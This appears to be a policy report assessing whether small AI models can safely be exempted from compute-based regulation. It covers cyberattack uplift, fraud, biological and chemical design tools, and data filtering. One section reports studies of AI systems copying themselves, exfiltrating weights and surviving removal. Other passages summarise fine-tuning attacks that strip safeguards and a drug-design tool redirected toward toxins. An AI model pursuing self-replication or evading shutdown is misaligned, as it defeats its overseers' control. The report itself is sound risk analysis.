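| Success rate at each step (q) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | Almost 100% |
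| 80% | 0.08% | 7% |
| 50% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 48 million |

This is a simplification, since a model can often retry a failed step. But it shows why repeated attempts can make up for slightly lower ability, yet barely help a much weaker model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models with far larger token budgets than usual. On AISI's network, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested there, stopped improving before it had used its 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The paper also found that separate parallel attempts help least on tasks where a model has to work step by step in a persistent environment, such as a software project. An intruder's work in a network is similar. AISI's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,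 reported no such plateau in the seven models it compared, so the limit may affect only some models.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that matching a model trained with ten times as much compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (10^1.4). At that rate, making up the sixteenfold gap in training compute between the 7-billion-parameter model from earlier sections and the EU's threshold would take about 49 times as much inference compute, which an attacker could easily afford. However, MIRI finds that the gains from extra inference compute level off, and that small models benefit more on easy tasks while large ones benefit more on long, hard ones.

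Finding flaws is better suited to cheap repetition, because each function is a short, separate task. Here false alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 10 of which contain real flaws, and a scanner finds all 10 but wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound ones. It produces

0.2 × 99,990 ≈ 20,000 false reports

so only about one report in 2,000 is real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take one person two and a half years.

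An attacker would have fewer reports to check than a defender, because an attacker can stop at the first usable flaw. An attacker would have to check about 1,800 reports on average to find a real flaw, while a defender who wants to fix all ten would have to check about 18,200.

Running the scan again would help only if the errors were random. In that case, keeping only the functions flagged in three separate scans would cut the false reports to about 800. But gpt-oss-20b made the same mistake about the repaired FreeBSD function in all three of Fort's runs. Changing the question works better, as clearbluejar's extra stage showed.

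An automatic check would work better still. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because software can detect them reliably while a program runs. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work this way. A small model with such a checker could be considerably more useful to an attacker than the models in these tests, provided it can set up the check properly.

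Mythos Preview's reports were much more reliable. Outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 they reviewed, or about 91 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic had sorted the reports first, so the rate for unsorted ones could be lower. By late May 2026 nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, and software maintainers had completed only 97 fixes. If maintainers are already this far behind, thousands of weaker reports from small models could delay important fixes.

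### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud requires a much less capable model than a network attack does. A fraud campaign consists of many short messages and can succeed even if most of them fail, and victims' replies show which ones worked. At gpt-oss-20b's price, $1,000 would pay for about 30 million emails of 300 tokens each, so the cost of the text is hardly an obstacle.

Puri estimated that ten second-hand graphics processors could run such campaigns. He based this on real cases, including an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each case into the text, images and speech that a model would have to produce, and measured the computing power needed for each on an older Nvidia chip. He then varied uncertain details, such as the length of a voice message, to get a range of computing power for each campaign.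 For most of them, a single Mac with a high-end chip would be enough.

The simulation measures only computing power, so it doesn't account for a fraudster's need to open accounts, get messages past spam filters and complete bank transfers.

Puri cites experiments with people as evidence that small models can persuade and deceive. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In other studies, people recognised fake images and cloned voices from very small models only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. His evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a large closed model. He argues that open models below 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking of chatbots,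 but that ranking is based on what users like, which is a poor measure of how well a chatbot deceives people.

If persuasion stops improving with size at around 7 billion parameters, an exemption based on size doesn't protect against it, and raising or lowering a compute threshold doesn't help. If these ordinary harms contribute to a catastrophe, they will most likely do so indirectly. AISI's simulated attacker starts with access to the network, which real attackers often get by sending a deceptive email. A small model might write the email, but someone or something more capable would have to carry out the rest of the attack.

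### Copying files and surviving as a copy

Some people also fear that an AI system could copy itself to other computers and keep running after people try to switch it off. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University claimed that several existing systems could copy themselves without human help, including one built on a 14-billion-parameter model, which fits on a personal computer.

The researchers gave the models much of what they needed to replicate. Each model had software that let it type commands, plan and respond to errors, along with access to its own files and a computer that could run a second copy. In the main tests, the researchers also told it to replicate. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. The models solved practical problems along the way rather than just following a fixed script, but copying files and starting a program are routine tasks for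 any model that can use a command line.

Simple computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s without any intelligence. A copy that could keep itself running when people tried to remove it would be new. Later evaluations therefore separately test the abilities this would require. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, covers obtaining money and computing power, taking a model's weights out of a protected system, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running for a long time. The frontier models of early 2025 managed many individual tasks, such as renting a server with an account they had been given, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Newer frontier models may do better, but the Fudan result doesn't show that a 14-billion-parameter model can do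 any of the harder parts.

A small model that copied itself would have far more computers it could run on than a large one. At 4 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 7 GB and could run on millions of ordinary computers, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needs a server. But the small model would be less able to earn money, avoid detection or recover when someone deletes it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, so copying them also gives a malicious person nothing new. The danger would come from a system that pursued its own goal and kept finding computers to run on after its owner lost control of it. Testers could look for this by giving a small model a limited budget on an isolated network, having someone try to remove it, and measuring how long it lasted.

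## What small specialised models can do in biology and chemistry

Some of the strongest design tools in biology and chemistry are small, at least by training compute, whereas small models used in cyberattacks are mostly weaker versions of large ones. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these design tools as narrow but highly capable. A narrow tool could be dangerous at a size where a chatbot is harmless, so a good safety record for small chatbots is little evidence that a narrow tool of the same size is safe.

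### Narrow ability and specific data

A genome model learns only to predict the next letter of DNA, which has four letters, whereas a general language model has to divide its parameters among law, cookery, computer code and everything else people write about. DNA sequences that don't work tend to die out, so the surviving ones contain patterns that reflect what works. A model that learns these patterns can estimate whether a mutation will damage a gene, or write a new sequence that resembles natural ones. Protein models learn from chains of amino acids in a similar way, and chemistry models learn from the structures of molecules.

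Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all of them specialised. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and known training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch thinks that the supply and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

One of the largest is Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula, which is only approximate for Evo 2's unusual architecture, gives

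6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table compares it with three protein models. The ESM3 figure comes from its developer, EvolutionaryScale, and is for the largest version.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | More than 10^22 | More than 100 times below | Below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 17 times below | 6 times above |
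| ESM3 | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 times below | 11 times above |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 times below | 22 times above |

All four are below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Tools that predict one property of a protein, as AlphaFold predicts shape, are even smaller. The largest of these tools take about a tenth as much training compute as the largest protein language models, according to Epoch AI.

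If data is the main constraint, progress may not be steady, so the earlier formula for how long a safe size stays safe doesn't work well here. A new set of laboratory measurements could suddenly give a biological model a new ability without any change in its size. Developers can also add data to an existing model cheaply. About a fifth of the models in Epoch's database are fine-tuned versions of others, and 58 of these build on the ESM-2 family.

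### The lower line for biology

The 2023 US executive order on AI was the first rule to treat biological models separately. It set an interim reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", a thousandth of its general threshold (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government how they protected their models and what their safety tests had found, but they didn't need permission to release them.

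The section that sets the lower line gives no reason for it, but the likely reason is that the general line would have missed every biological model that existed at the time. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the lower line, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which had used 170 times less compute than the general line. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the lower line. The 10^23 line therefore picked out the largest biological models of the time, much as 10^26 was meant to pick out the largest language models. It didn't mark a level at which biological models become dangerous, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats as an open question whether compute correlates with their risk at all.

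The word "primarily" also left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases, but most of its training data was text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it. Epoch noted that a model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Public databases hold roughly 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or about 2 trillion tokens if we assume 300 tokens per sequence. That is only a fifth of the total, so a developer could have trained such a model on all of them and stayed exempt.

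The lower threshold for biological models never became a permanent rule. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, proposed quarterly reports for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and left biological models to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the executive order four months later.

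No federal rule appears to have replaced the biological threshold, and the California and New York laws have only the general one. In December 2025, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested that Congress instead give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the authority to define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society (Pannu, 2025). In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still described oversight of such risks as something Congress might consider.

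### What researchers built and what they only predicted

The best-known warning from chemistry is a 2022 paper by Urbina and three colleagues about a small drug-discovery company's software. The software proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on weapons control, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it produced about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons agents.

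Nobody made any of these molecules. The presence of known agents among them suggests that the predictions weren't meaningless, but an attacker could already have read about those agents. The unfamiliar molecules would be more useful to an attacker, but the only evidence that they are toxic is the software's scores. Some may be impossible to make, or less toxic than predicted. The experiment does show that a small company's ordinary research tool could be used to search for poisons with very little extra work, and that a rule based on training compute would not have covered the tool.

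Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute produced stronger evidence in work that first appeared in 2025. They used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then built some of the designs. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of those designs produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*.

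That result is physical and came from models below the EU threshold, but it doesn't show that the same models could design a virus that harms people. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that Evo 2's developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and that the model did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The weights are public, so somebody could fine-tune the model on the missing data, though it is uncertain how well that would work. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models still had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

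The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for dangerous capabilities. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (to be examined case by case). Several of the Red tools can help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open source.

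The largest known biological training runs used around 10^24 FLOP, so all 13 Red tools probably fall below the EU's threshold. If the ratings are right, they are strong evidence against the claim that every model below such a threshold is safe. But the index assesses capabilities and is not an experiment, so a Red rating doesn't mean that anyone has made a dangerous pathogen with the tool, or that an attacker could.

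### The steps after a design

The main reply to these findings is that an attacker with a design would still have to obtain materials, turn the design into physical genetic material or a chemical, and produce and test the result. Each step takes skill and money and gives others a chance to notice the attempt.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

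Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

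The partial results favoured people with language models. About 69 percent of them kept cells growing, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which suggested that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

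Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that manual technique was a large part of the difficulty. Bad advice also contributed. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models could give better advice, so bad advice may already be a smaller barrier than it was in 2025, even if people's manual skills haven't improved.

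In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, chose their materials from a list, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that someone who passed could set up a laboratory alone.

The trial tested frontier language models, so its evidence about small models is useful but indirect. If small models are about a year behind in biology, as they are on some general tests, those that run on a gaming graphics card may by now be roughly as capable as the models in the trial, and their help to novices is probably modest. Nobody has measured that lag for laboratory advice. The trial also provides no evidence about genome models or drug-design software, because it didn't compare people with and without such tools.

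Sellers of synthetic DNA can interrupt an attack at a later step by checking orders against lists of dangerous sequences. The United States recently imposed new rules on such orders, and a Senate bill would make screening mandatory. Teran, who tracks AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, reports that analysts see a weakness in the bill because design tools may soon produce working sequences that don't match anything on a list. A small design tool could therefore weaken one of the barriers that are supposed to stop a design from causing harm.

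### Help for people who already have skill

A genome model is of little use to someone who can't interpret the sequences it produces, let alone build them. Specialised tools should therefore mainly help people with training, so the failure of novices in a laboratory is weak evidence of what these tools make possible. GovAI argues that some biological tools could advance science in ways that make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill needed for an attack.

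A simple expression separates the two effects. If N people have the skills for an attack, each has a chance p of carrying one out in a given year, and an attack kills D people on average, then

expected deaths per year = N × p × D

A chatbot that teaches laboratory methods would mainly raise N, while a tool that finds a worse pathogen would mainly raise D, which determines whether an attack is a catastrophe. A tool that raised D enough might matter a great deal even if only a few hundred people could use it.

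Very few trained biologists want to kill anyone, which is reassuring, and those who do may not need AI. Progress in the tools was also "steady, incremental" in early 2026, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026). A government that wanted to limit access to the most dangerous tools would have fairly few legitimate users to check.

However, expert tools are becoming easier for non-experts to use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that general AI agents can already choose and run biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Teran finds that AI gives novices little help with hands-on work but substantial help with biology done on a computer. A novice with an agent might produce a design but fail in the laboratory, as most of Hong's participants did. Someone with laboratory training but no programming skill might get further.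 Regulators judging a small biological tool should assume that its user also has a strong general model.

### Training data as a trigger

A compute threshold set for language models doesn't work for biology models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses all the specialised models in the table, and one of 10^23 still misses ESM2-15B and nearly all fine-tuned models. Lowering it further would cover many harmless university projects without identifying the dangerous ones, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it learned.

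A model's training data may be a better guide to its risk than its size. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments restrict access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data, much as they do with medical records. Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said ordinary chatbots were not the concern, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). The proposal sorts data into five levels, from data that anyone may use to the most sensitive, such as data on mutations that would make the Covid-19 virus more contagious, according to Social Mag's *L'alerte glaçante des chercheurs*.

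The researchers want to control the data, but a regulator could use the same levels to decide which models lose an exemption. Anyone who trained or fine-tuned a model on data above a certain level would have to assess the model's risks before release, however little compute they used. Like a compute threshold, this rule would apply before training begins. It would also close the gap left by the word "primarily" in the executive order, because it would cover models trained on any amount of the sensitive data, even if most of their training data was something else.

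Such a rule need not cover many models. Among the 1,009 biological models whose training data Epoch could identify, 38 (under 4 percent) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of those 38 are probably for ordinary public health work.

A rule triggered by any viral data would be much worse because it would catch a large share of protein models. About 2 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, come from viruses. So the rule needs a list of what is dangerous, and Pannu said that no list with expert backing exists. A developer could also lie about the data it used, which is harder for outsiders to check than the number of chips in a data centre.

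Cost is also a fair objection, because universities build most of these models. The engineering biology group EBRC, in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), argued that controlling access to tools would cost academic groups too much and was probably not justified for current ones. A risk assessment is less burdensome, but only 2.5 percent of the models in Epoch's database have a documented one. RAND plans an online calculator that would let developers make a first assessment themselves.

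Training data is a weaker guide to risk in chemistry. Drug developers need toxicity data so that their software can avoid harmful molecules, and Urbina's group used such data to look for them. A rule triggered by toxicity data would apply to the companies that take the most care over safety. A regulator would probably have to test what chemical software can generate and consider who can use it.

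## How different exemption rules would treat the same models

A chatbot, a genome model and a distilled copy of a frontier model can take similar amounts of compute to train but need very different precautions. One way to compare exemption rules is to apply each rule to the same few models and see which ones it wrongly exempts or wrongly covers.

Three of the five models here exist. For GPT-NeoX-20B and the genome model Evo 2, the table below uses the earlier estimates of training compute. For the third, gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives only a rough number of chip-hours, nearly ten times fewer than the 2.1 million H100-hours that the larger gpt-oss-120b needed. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent of the rated speed when it trained Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).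 At 40 percent, gpt-oss-20b took about

(2.1 × 10^5 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate, used earlier, is 5.5 × 10^23.

The other two models are hypothetical. The first is a 30-billion-parameter model that a start-up trains on 15 trillion tokens, many of them written by a 2026 frontier model. Training takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the start-up publishes the weights. A small research group trains the second with a new method of the kind Byrnes fears, using only 10^22 FLOP.

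To judge whether a rule gives the wrong result, we need some assumptions about how dangerous each model is. GPT-NeoX-20B is harmless by today's standards, and gpt-oss-20b is probably safe too. Nobody has shown that Evo 2 is dangerous, but someone should check what it can do after retraining on viruses. We assume that the distilled model has kept a dangerous ability from its teacher, and that the new-method system is as capable as Byrnes expects.

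In the table, the relative line is a tenth of the largest training run so far. The falling line starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year. Its row shows how long it would take for a new model with the same compute to lose its exemption. The developer rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research.

| Rule | GPT-NeoX-20B | gpt-oss-20b | Evo 2 | Distilled 30B model | New-method system |
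|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training compute (FLOP)* | *5.7 × 10^22 (estimate)* | *3 to 5.5 × 10^23 (estimate)* | *2.2 × 10^24 (estimate)* | *2.7 × 10^24 (assumed)* | *10^22 (assumed)* |
| Fixed line at 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fixed line with power to designate | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt unless designated | Exempt unless designated | Exempt unless discovered |
| Relative line | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
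| Falling line | Covered after 4.7 years | Covered after 2.6 to 3.2 years | Covered after 1.4 years | Covered after 1.2 years | Covered after 6.3 years |
| Short test before wide release | Passes | Probably passes | Needs a biology test | Probably flagged | Never tested |
| Developer rule | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

### Where the compute lines and the short test fail

The fixed compute threshold wrongly exempts the distilled model and the new-method system, and leaves Evo 2 unchecked. It doesn't impose unnecessary precautions on any of the five models, but it covers more ordinary large models every year. A regulator can apply it knowing only how much compute each developer used, but Epoch AI found that the developers of several large models had disclosed too little to estimate this directly.

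A regulator with the power to designate models below the line could catch the distilled model if it learned of the model's abilities before the start-up published it. That is hard when nobody has to test exempt models. Evo 2 would need separate criteria because it would score badly on any test of general ability. Designation could also burden a harmless model if officials act on suspicion. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Small developers would find such uncertainty especially hard to plan around.

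The relative line makes the same mistakes as the fixed one and gets worse at catching small models as the largest training runs grow. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run anywhere, including runs that companies keep secret.

A compute line that falls over time would cover models like the distilled one after about 14 months, too late for the one the start-up publishes today. It would cover research projects the size of GPT-NeoX-20B about a year and a half before the new-method system, and lowering it faster wouldn't change that order. Any compute line low enough to cover the new-method system also covers the other four models. To decide how fast to lower the line, the regulator has to know how fast training is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that differ enormously.

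A short test is the only one of the six rules that would probably catch the start-up's distilled model before release. It would wrongly exempt the new-method system, because the developers may not release anything before the system becomes dangerous. It would also require a needless test of GPT-NeoX-20B, although a short automatic test costs little. The regulator has to know which abilities to test for, keep the questions private, and have a separate test for models that work with DNA instead of English.

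### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for the developer rule in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The $1 billion figure comes from their sample legal text, which covers anyone who spent that much on AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at models with broad, human-like abilities counts, so spending on a genome model wouldn't count toward the total.

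Their argument is partly practical. A law based on training compute has to specify whether to count failed runs, generating synthetic data, and learning that continues after release, and when a changed model becomes a new one. Companies' spending changes more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow it more easily. A company might try to split itself up to stay below a spending limit, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one.

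The best argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is that danger often comes from a company's models, staff and security in combination. A company might have a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together they could create a risk that neither creates alone. A company could also run hundreds of small models as one system, or let a rival steal a training method that makes small models far more capable. A rule that exempts models below a compute threshold might exempt every small model involved, while a rule that covers the developer lets a regulator look at everything the company does.

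This is why gpt-oss-20b is covered in the table even though its compute is far below the threshold. If the rule required full tests of every model a covered company released, the company would have to test gpt-oss-20b needlessly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow lighter duties, such as regular reports on any dangerous new abilities in the company's models.

A developer rule would miss a dangerous model trained by a small developer, such as the start-up in the table, but would cover the same model if a large company had trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no "very good answer". A second developer rule might cover smaller firms if only a manageable number could build such models, but they doubt the number would stay manageable once dangerous abilities spread. They think strict limits on owning or using models would threaten personal liberty, and they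 favour heavy spending on defences. A developer rule is therefore a sensible way to supervise the largest companies, but it can't justify exempting everyone else.

They also discuss mixed rules, which would cover a company's wider activities once it had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. The start-up would still be exempt. A rule covering any developer whose model showed a dangerous ability would close that gap, but they warn that triggers of this kind reward developers for not testing for such abilities. Making the tests compulsory removes much of that incentive.

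### Duties that grow in steps

A rule can require something between full testing and none. Koessler and colleagues describe how the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million, with room for judgement in between.

For AI models, the original developer could first run a short automatic screen before any wide release. Full testing, including fine-tuning for dangerous tasks, would follow if the screen flagged the model or if a comparable model gave cause for concern. A comparable model could be the teacher from which the model was distilled, a larger version from the same developer, or a model with similar scores that someone had misused. Under this rule, GPT-NeoX-20B would need only the screen, but the distilled model would need full testing because of its teacher,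 even if it passed the screen.

Results for a comparable model can also spare a developer some work. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks, and the results are indirect evidence about gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model answered only 7 percent of questions correctly on a test of facts, compared with 17 percent for the larger one. The two were much closer in competitive programming, where the smaller model was rated 2,516 and the larger one 2,622 when they could use tools. The larger model's results are therefore good evidence about the smaller one in biology, where factual knowledge matters a lot, but weaker evidence in cybersecurity, where the smaller one might do better on some tasks.

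An example with invented figures shows why testing in steps can be worthwhile. Suppose a screen costs $5,000 and a full test costs $1 million. One small model in 1,000 is dangerous, and publishing a dangerous model creates a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. As in the earlier example, the screen catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The full test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models it is used on.

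| Policy | Average testing cost per model | Expected loss avoided per model |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | $0 | $0 |
| Full test for every model | $1 million | $900,000 |
| Screen, then full test if flagged | $56,000 | $810,000 |

Fully testing every model costs more than it saves. Testing in steps avoids almost as much harm for about an eighteenth of the cost, and it would still be worth doing if the expected loss were ten times smaller. But if only one model in 100,000 were dangerous, even testing in steps would cost more than it saved, which is a reason not to require a separate screen for every hobbyist's modified copy of a model.

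Of the two errors, needless testing is also easier to correct. A regulator that finds it has been testing harmless models can stop, but no one can recall released weights. Needless testing can still do lasting damage if it leads a research group to abandon a project. Black and colleagues designed GPT-NeoX-20B partly for coding but did not test that ability before publication, because they had underestimated the difficulty and cost of the existing tests. A public laboratory that ran the screen for free would remove much of this burden.

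Each exemption would also have an expiry date. For a whole class of models, the earlier formula sets the date. If there is a tenfold margin between the exempt models and the largest ones tested, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the exemption would last about a year. Regulators could renew it after testing larger models again. When a single model's exemption expired, the model would be screened again with the latest tools and fine-tuning methods.

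If a model fails a repeated screen after its weights are public, the only remaining responses are to warn defenders and withhold any stronger version. Tests before an open release therefore need a larger safety margin, and any protection has to be built into the model.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Most safeguards inside open-weight models are easy to remove, because they suppress what a model knows without erasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without hazardous material would be harder to make dangerous. They trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

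The filter looked for words associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document with at least two such words, about 8 percent of the total. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

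The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not appear to decline. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000. The attack took 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 of the original training compute, far too little to reach any proposed compute threshold.

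An attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material could be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the questions and text they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. But nobody knows how much genuinely dangerous material an attacker would need.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a model a passage that contained the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics blocked this attack, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They note that someone who can search for the passage gains little from the model. The model may help more, though, if it can combine many passages or explain them to a novice. The experiment also tested only weak models on multiple-choice questions,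 so it doesn't show that filtering would stop a capable model from helping someone with laboratory work.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data too. It then retrained versions of gpt-oss-120b to answer every request and connected them to a web browser, and they could still put together information about every stage of creating a biological threat. It is hard to tell how much the filter achieved without an unfiltered version for comparison. The developer of a distilled model would also have to filter the teacher model's answers, because the student could otherwise learn from them what the filter had removed from ordinary text.

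O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents but fails for general tendencies, such as toxic language, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. They didn't test cybersecurity, but the same reasoning suggests that filtering would be less effective there. Attacking software relies largely on ordinary programming skill, which models learn from vast amounts of harmless code. A model trained without hacking guides could still recognise memory errors, but removing the code too would ruin the model for programmers. Small models also retain coding ability better than facts, as the two gpt-oss models show. A regulator could reasonably accept careful filtering in place of some biology tests, but would still need to test the model's cyber skills.
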